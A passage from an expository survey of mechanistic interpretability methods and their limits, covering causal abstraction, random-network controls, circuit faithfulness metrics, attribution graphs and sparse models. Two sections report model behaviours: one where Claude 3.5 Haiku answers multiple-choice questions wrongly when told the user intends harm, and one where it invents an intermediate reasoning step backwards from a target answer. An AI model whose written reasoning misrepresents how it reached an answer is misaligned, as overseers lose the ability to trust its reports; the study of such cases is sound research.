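As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy, which examined only the sparser circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models perform far more computations than an XOR network does, so extrapolating to them from the growth with width alone would be rash.

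The totals also include interpretations that barely differ. For another XOR network, the paper lists two interpretations of one circuit that disagree only about the output neuron. If P and Q are the neurons that feed it, the output neuron computes "not P" in one interpretation and "Q and not P" in the other. These differ only when P and Q are both off, which never happens on ordinary inputs because, under both interpretations, Q is on whenever P is off. The difference therefore doesn't matter for predicting the network's output, and an experimenter would have to force both neurons off to detect it.

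### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, and it relies on interventions of this kind. One task on which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study it uses four items, x₁ to x₄. The network has to decide whether two statements, "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄", are both true or both false. A natural algorithm computes L (whether x₁ = x₂) and R (whether x₃ = x₄), and then outputs whether L = R. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher does the following:

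1. Choose an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Assign some coordinates to L and others to R.
2. Intervene on the algorithm. On the base input (a, a, b, c), L is true and R is false, so the output is "false". On a second input, (d, e, f, f), L is false. Putting this value of L into the base run makes L and R both false, so the output becomes "true".
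3. Make the same change in the network. Save the coordinates for L from the second input, insert them into the base run, convert back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the network also outputs "true".

Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives the interchange-intervention accuracy:

IIA = (pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs)

Ordinary patching shows whether a component affects the output. This test is more demanding because it also checks whether the new output matches the algorithm's prediction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not determine where a variable is represented. The first step therefore assigns separate coordinates to separate variables.

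If φ leaves the activations unchanged, each variable has to occupy particular neurons, but if φ is a rotation, a variable can lie along directions that involve many neurons. Researchers usually train φ to make the network and the algorithm match.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

The definition does not require φ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network perfectly, provided that:

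- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- in every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task.

The swapped values must also be ones that some input could produce, as in the steps above. Roughly, the theorem holds because φ can recover the input from the activations and compute L and R from it. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can compute the algorithm's answer and return activations that lead to it, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

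The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. More importantly, the theorem shows only that a suitable φ exists, not that training would find one or that the map would work on new inputs.

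In the experiments, training often found such a φ. The researchers tested language models on indirect object identification, in which a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a coin to" should continue with "Anna". Their algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible φ, Pythia models with random weights matched the algorithm almost perfectly, although they could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

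Flexible maps also removed evidence about where the network stores information. In the task with four items, L and R were much harder to find with linear maps in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with non-linear maps, both could be found almost perfectly in all three. Whether we conclude that the network stores L in its early layers would therefore depend on the choice of map.

One control did expose the problem. The match broke down when the test sentences contained names that φ had not seen in training. An ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed this, because the maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names.

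### Restricting the map in advance

The natural reply is to allow only simple maps. In 1988 Hilary Putnam made an argument similar to the theorem, that any ordinary physical object implements any finite automaton if we have enough freedom in how we interpret its states. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by also requiring the right causal and counterfactual relations. Interchange interventions already test such relations, so *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger argument of the same type. The restriction to simple maps therefore needs some other justification.

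Some evidence favors linear maps. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the name task around training step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes the linear map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalize that intuition. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect the feature to be linear. Otherwise, researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

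*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead, by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. One of its more expressive maps made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The real variable might still exist in a non-linear form, which a linear map would miss. If a researcher tries ever more flexible maps until one gives a high IIA, that score is weak evidence. It would mean more if the researcher had chosen the map beforehand.

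### Random networks as controls

A network with random weights has no learned algorithm, so a method that finds one in it has produced a false positive. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this control on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features sampled from each SAE, and they measured how well the language model could use each description to recognise the tokens that activated the feature.

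In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. They fell to nearly chance only when the researchers replaced the embedding of every token with fresh noise each time it appeared. Some of the structure that SAEs find may therefore come from the text. Suppose the embeddings are x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

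Wx = (WD)z

which is the same sparse list with different directions, and an SAE can still look for it.

Heap and colleagues found that SAE features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. They therefore do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. But the average score did not capture this difference, so a good average score does not show that training created the features.

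*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making such controls routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without a correction for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper's basic test runs the same interpretability method on B randomised networks and computes

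p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The paper applied this test to probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. The words in a review carry a lot of information about its sentiment, and that information can pass through random layers. A probe's success at this task is therefore poor evidence of what training added, though the result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. In a different experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. In the final layers, probes on the trained model clearly beat probes on versions with random layers, so the test can also support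 a finding.

Beating a random network still leaves open which explanation of the trained network is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats an explanation e as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions q it should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure error. The quantity to minimise is

L(e) = average over q of error(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

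The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest L, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them and the uncertainty from limited data. Readers can then see which questions and candidates the researcher chose, although the researcher can still choose ones that favour a preferred explanation. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

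Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has only one true mechanism. Researchers can accept this view and still treat explanations as estimates, because they would still need evidence to distinguish the true mechanism from the alternatives.

### Circuits that change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. They found the circuits with edge attribution patching, a family of methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. These methods then keep the most important connections. They compared circuits by Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 20 connections each, 14 of them shared, have an index of 14/26,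 or 0.54.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples | 0.56 | 44% |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The last row covers only two of the three tasks, so its error rate is not strictly comparable with the others.

Part of the variation reflects real differences in a connection's effect across inputs. When Méloux and colleagues patched each connection exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. The gradient estimates were noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the average. Circuit selection then keeps or drops each connection based on its score, so small differences in scores can change the circuit.

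Changing the method's settings could have larger effects. In one task, a model must complete a year so that it is later than a year already given in the prompt. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, two reasonable settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The circuits' answers differed from the model's on 20% and 19% of inputs, so there was little reason to prefer either circuit on accuracy.

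Low overlap between circuits can mean that the method found no good circuit, rather than several good ones. On indirect object identification, circuits for the same model also overlapped very little, but they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability from non-identifiability, because more data or better estimates might make unstable circuits converge. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings. But the index counts every connection equally, so a circuit could fail this test even if its most important connections never changed.

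### When the choice does not matter

Rival explanations of a network could be harmless if they all predict the same result for whatever a developer plans to do. Physicists can similarly describe the same mechanical system with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian equations, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Explanations of a network, however, may agree about the results of some plans and disagree about others.

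*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output is therefore always X. A circuit that contains only A also outputs X, as does one that contains only B. Their predictions differ once someone intervenes on A:

| | No intervention | A forced to 1 | A forced to 0 |
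|---|---|---|---|
| Network | X | 1 | X |
| Circuit with A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | X | X | X |
| Circuit with A and B | X | 1 | X |

The choice between the circuits does not affect predictions of the output from the input, but it matters if the output is a behaviour that a developer wants to disable. The circuit with only A implies that switching off A is enough, but the network would still produce the behaviour through B. Preferring small circuits makes the problem worse, because it excludes the correct circuit, which contains both A and B, and gives no reason to choose between the other two. Adding interventions on A and B to the test leaves only the correct circuit. But this requires knowing where the redundant pathways are, which in a large network is usually part of what researchers are trying to discover.

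In larger models, alternative circuits are sometimes interchangeable and sometimes not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that had different connections but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Ambiguity may therefore be worse on difficult questions, and choosing examples that the model answers confidently could make circuits seem unique more often than they are.

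A developer who plans to remove one component can often remove it and observe the effect without first deciding between the explanations. This works only for inputs the developer can test. For other inputs, the developer has to predict the effect from an explanation, and two explanations that agreed in every test may predict different results.

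## How much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for

An explanation can pass every test researchers have tried and still cover only part of a behaviour. Researchers often report the part they have explained as a percentage. To interpret that percentage, we need to know what they counted as the behaviour and what they did to the rest of the network during the test.

### The indirect-object circuit

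The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found 26 attention heads that carry out roughly these steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred.
2. Heads at the final position pick up this information and steer other heads away from "John".
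3. Those other heads, the "name movers", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Let F(M) be the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, averaged over many such sentences. It was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. To test a circuit C, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside C with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. F(C) is the average score difference that remains. They then judged the circuit in three ways:

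- It is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- It is complete if the two still agree when both lose the same components. For every subset K of C, |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| should be small, where M∖K is the model without K.
- It is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. For every component v in C, there should be some K without v for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K∪{v}))| is large.

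The completeness criterion is meant to detect redundancy. If a network can produce its output through either of two nodes, as in the earlier example, a circuit with only one of them is faithful but not complete.

The indirect-object circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so Wang and colleagues credited it with 87% of the model's performance. Every component passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original difference. The circuit did worse on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small discrepancies, but a search for bad cases found subsets for which the circuit and model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original 3.56.

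A simpler circuit that left out two groups of heads came within 0.1 of the model's average, closer than the fuller circuit did. One of the omitted groups lowers the correct name's score, so leaving it out may have brought the circuit's average closer to the model's while making the explanation less accurate.

The 87% also refers to a narrow behaviour. As with patching, the test leaves out what the sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to explain which name comes next, not why the next word is a name. The model gives "Mary" and its counterparts an average probability of just 49%, and F doesn't measure most of what happens to the remaining probability. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place. The model can't do the task when every MLP after the first layer is removed, so the circuit depends on components that the account doesn't describe.

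The account led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the right name by picking the one that occurs only once, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. The rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence instead repeated John, the name that already occurred twice. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

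### Components that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had begun to copy the name. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same phenomenon in whole attention layers during the recall of facts. When researchers remove one layer, another increases its effect.

Such self-repair means that the effect of removing a component can differ greatly from the component's contribution. If a head adds 3 to the right answer's score, and removing it leads later components to add 2 more than before, the score falls by only 1. Ranking components by the effect of removing them would place this head far too low in a description of the intact model, but that effect is the relevant measure for a developer who wants to disable the behaviour.

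Components other than dedicated backups can also compensate for a removed head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair in many later layers on text from the whole training distribution, though the effect was imperfect, noisy and stronger for some heads than for others. One cause is a small set of MLP neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components have written. When the experimenter removes a head, these neurons erase less, which offsets part of the loss.

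### How the test changes the score

Many papers convert the score difference into a percentage:

recovered = 100% × (circuit's score difference) / (full model's score difference)

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices involved in measuring how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for. The experimenter decides how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths, and what to put in place of the missing activations. The experimenter also decides whether to intervene at every token position, whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

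They then retested the indirect-object circuit. The score fell when they took replacement activations from a single other prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position. It rose when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads. With connections cut and token positions kept separate, the median score was well over 100%, although this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. Some other versions scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

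The percentage a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's score differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. If we average first and then divide, the circuit recovers 80%. If we divide first and then average, it recovers 125%. On the real circuit, the second method also gave substantially higher figures. Recovery varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero. The circuit matches the model on average, but not on many individual sentences.

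These tests can disagree even about a model whose correct circuit should be beyond dispute. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers that a program had compiled from known algorithms. One of these transformers computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the model, which implies that the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, which implies that it doesn't. Both answers are correct, because working out the positions is part of the task under the first test but not under the second.

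A circuit's score depends on the ablation used to measure it. Scores of 87% and 95% for two circuits may not be comparable if different teams tested them.

### Attribution graphs

The indirect-object study explains one task across many prompts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method that explains one output token on one prompt, and needs no guess about the mechanism beforehand. It has six steps:

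1. Train a replacement for the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads what enters an MLP and learns to predict what comes out. In the cross-layer version, features read the residual stream xₖ at one layer k, and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones: aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ) and ŷₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ Dₖ→ₗ aₖ. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, so few features are active at once.
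2. Choose a prompt and add an error term, eₗ = yₗ − ŷₗ, at every layer and token position. This supplies whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Freeze the attention. The researchers record where each head attends in the original model, along with the rescaling factors, and hold these fixed.
4. Calculate the edges. With attention frozen, features influence one another linearly. The edge from feature s to feature t is aₛwₛₜ, the activation of s times a fixed weight, and the edges into t add up to its total input.
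5. Prune. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Removing about 90% of the nodes typically loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. Group related features by hand, then suppress or strengthen them in the original model to see whether the predicted changes follow.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph contains a two-step path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model uses the two-step path.

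It is harder to say how much of the computation such a graph covers. With its error terms, the replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only because the researchers defined the error terms to make it do so. Without them, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error terms, which nobody can interpret.

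Since matching outputs are not enough, Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed features in both the replacement and the original model and compared the effects. The graph's predictions of how strongly one feature affects another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects in the original model. One layer after a disturbance, the two models had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

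Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their figure is a rough personal estimate for prompts that researchers chose, so the share could be quite different for a random sample of user prompts.

Error terms cause some failures. On a deliberately garbled request for malware, almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Frozen attention causes another kind of failure. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly shows that this prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why an attention head attended to that word, which is what matters most in an induction circuit. Similarly,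 for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the correct option, but not how it recognised that option.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later addressed this second problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They explain where a head attends by pairs of features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to, and add this information to the graphs. In summer 2025, Anthropic also published work on a new type of transcoder and on toy cases in which transcoders go wrong. Other groups can now run the method with a library for popular open-weight models, which Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

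### Where to break a line

The methods have worked well on some narrow questions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than a page, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and calculate whether the next word will fit.

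The model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Ten features cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts. A linear probe predicts the count from early activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but this accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

The curve makes comparison possible. If the model stored the count i and the line width k as plain numbers, a head that multiplied them would get ik, which just keeps growing and doesn't reveal when i is close to k. Suppose instead that the model places both on a circle, at angles wi and wk. A head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle wδ before taking the dot product, which gives

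cos(w(k − i − δ))

This is largest when exactly δ characters remain. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but several "boundary heads" work in much the same way. Each has a different offset, because a single head could not distinguish, for example, 5 remaining characters from 17. Near the end of the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

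Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional space damaged predictions mainly where a new line was due. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long, the limit was 50, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers could change whether the model started a new line by substituting the average activations for other character counts. They also considered a rival mechanism, in which the probability of every word that is too long moves to the line break. That would leave the other words' relative probabilities as they are in the same text without line breaks. The predictions with and without line breaks were quite different, so the model doesn't seem to work this way.

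This explanation is much fuller than most but still incomplete. On real data, the flat boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. The score is below a perfect 1 partly because the boundary uses only three dimensions and partly because the model doesn't always guess the next word correctly. Gurnee and colleagues say that the geometric analysis took a lot of researcher time and would be difficult for concepts less tidy than a count. They had made little progress when they first tried probing and patching without an attribution graph, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

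The findings only partly carry over to other cases. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models and four tasks, such as tracking indentation and bracket depth. They found such curves where the model could work out the quantity from individual tokens. Where it had to combine information across positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an attempt to reproduce the line-breaking results, found that model size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks.

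### Wrong answers under harm pressure

The second example also concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku and uses the newer method for explaining attention. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 correct answers), about what one would expect from guessing. A model that reliably picked the wrong option would have scored close to zero, so the drop alone is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy.

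Goel and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that the harmful context changes which answer the model treats as true. They tested this with a feature that is normally active on correct options. Its activation weakened under harm pressure, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one. This explanation is therefore unlikely for most of the questions, if the feature is a good indicator of what the model treats as true.

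The attention heads often attended more to the incorrect option, so something must go wrong at or before this stage. If the heads still selected the correct option and a later layer reversed the choice, they should have continued to attend more to the correct one.

The evidence favours the remaining explanation, that features related to refusal interfere with these heads. One such feature is normally active when the model detects a harmful request and offers something else instead. Accuracy rose to 93% when the researchers suppressed this feature, and also when they suppressed only its influence on where some of the middle-layer heads attend. The feature interacts with features that detect harmful phrases, and this reduces attention. The strength of this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature barely interacts with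 the "correct answer" feature, so it does little to counteract it directly.

A further experiment tested this in the opposite direction. If the heads avoid whatever looks harmful, making the incorrect option look more harmful should push them towards the correct one. Doing so raised accuracy to 81%. But making the correct option look less harmful did not reliably help, which we would not expect from the simple version of the account. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm across many layers and features. They found that error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways they have not worked out.

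Suppressing one feature recovered about 45 of the 52 percentage points that the model had lost. This doesn't mean that the feature explains 45/52 of the mechanism, because a strong enough push on one part can override others. The account also doesn't explain what activates the feature or where the mechanism came from. The base model, before it was trained to be an assistant, got every question right despite the harmful statements. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the study like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

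### Reasoning and agent tasks

The line-breaking and harm-pressure studies both explain a choice the model makes in a single token. When a model reasons at length or works as an agent, it may write thousands of tokens before the behaviour someone wants to explain.

The graphs grow quickly with the length of the text. In the largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active on each token. A 20-token prompt would therefore have 4,700 active features, which form about 11 million pairs. A 5,000-token transcript would have nearly 1.2 million, which form about 690 billion pairs. The method has to find the minority of these pairs that matter.

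Each graph also explains only one output token. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. At that rate, explaining 5,000 tokens would take a person several years of full-time work. Researchers would presumably pick out the important tokens, such as the one where an agent decides to delete a file. But the graph for that token doesn't explain the preceding text, including what the model wrote. If the graph leads back to a sentence in the agent's notes, the researcher needs another graph to explain that sentence.

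Taking the notes at face value instead is risky. In one case study by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku started from a target answer and worked backwards to make up an intermediate result that would lead to it. Someone who read only the written steps would have misunderstood how the model reached its answer.

Small inaccuracies also accumulate. If an explanation predicts each of 100 successive choices with 99% accuracy, and its errors are independent, it predicts the whole sequence correctly only 37% of the time. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent's early mistakes change what it sees later. After a single wrong prediction, the explanation may go on to describe a series of actions that the agent never took.

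One study of poetry covers more than one token. Before writing the second line of a couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", and these influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether Haiku plans only some of the time or the replacement model missed the features in the other half. The study still covers only a line of verse, and Barez and colleagues warn that as models grow, they may develop reasoning that researchers cannot yet trace.

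### Training models to be readable

Ordinary models are hard to reverse-engineer, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models that would be easier. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

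They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that performed well enough while holding everything outside it at its average over the whole training distribution. This test is more demanding than the one for the indirect-object circuit, which used averages over similar prompts that already contain part of the solution. The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the small circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

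One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's components have 41 connections in total, so most of these connections are used for something else.

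Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so the signal is roughly

(number of open brackets) / (number of tokens)

Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 per token, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The circuit should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the full model and similarly capable dense models both do this.

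For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Interpretation is also still slow: they took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand, though they had chosen circuits that seemed simple.

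A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models each have a meaning of their own, far more than in dense models. This would help researchers find circuits without choosing a task first, though the same weight can contribute differently to several circuits.

The findings from sparse models apply less certainly to ordinary, dense ones. They show that some behaviours don't need large circuits, so the task's difficulty alone doesn't explain the size of a dense model's circuit. But a dense model may solve the same task differently. It may also use a compact mechanism that lies along directions other than individual neurons and channels, and so looks large when Gao and colleagues count the connections between them. Both kinds of model make the same mistake on long lists,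 which suggests some similarity, but any model that averages over its context could make that mistake.

To study dense models more directly, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one at every layer. They trained each pair to still give the dense model's output when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. If this worked well, researchers could read a circuit in the sparse model and test it in the dense one. The results so far are preliminary. The sparse model is also another replacement model, so it could reproduce the dense model's activations by a different mechanism.

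## What complexity theory says about arbitrary networks

Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits by training a different kind of model. More often, researchers have to search for circuits in a network that someone else has already trained in the ordinary way. Better methods may speed this up, but some searches require a lot of computation whatever the method, and computational complexity theory studies which ones.

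### Hard searches with nothing hidden

A decision problem is a general question with a yes-or-no answer in each particular case. One example is whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For the list 3, 9, 14, 20, 31 and the target 37, the answer is yes, because 3 + 14 + 20 = 37. Five numbers allow only 32 selections, but each extra number doubles the count, so 100 numbers allow about 10³⁰.

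Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. The sum problem is in NP because anyone can check a selection by adding it up. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The sum problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists think that none exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

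The sum problem gives us every number, but it is hard because there are so many ways to combine them, so more information wouldn't help. A network can be hard to analyze for the same reason, even when we have all its weights. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) computes "a or b", and 1 − a computes "not a". By combining these, we can build a network for any logical formula. Asking whether some input of 0s and 1s makes this network output 1 is the same as asking whether the formula can be true. That problem, called satisfiability, is NP-complete, so the question about networks is NP-hard.

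*Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) proves that some basic searches for circuits are infeasible even when an experimenter can observe and alter every part of a network. On this basis, it argues against the hope of many cognitive scientists that such access would make artificial networks much easier to understand than brains.

### Three questions about circuits

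The same researchers gave a fuller analysis a year later. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study MLPs and treat each neuron as a unit. A circuit C is a subset of the neurons in a network M, and they run it with the other neurons removed. Three of their definitions are:

- A circuit is sufficient for an input x if C(x) = M(x). The whole network always qualifies, so the useful question is whether a circuit of at most u neurons does.
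- A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller selection of its own neurons is also sufficient. The network may still contain a smaller circuit elsewhere.
- A circuit is global if it is sufficient for every possible input. Otherwise it is local.

The difficulty depends on which question one asks:

| Task | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
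| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

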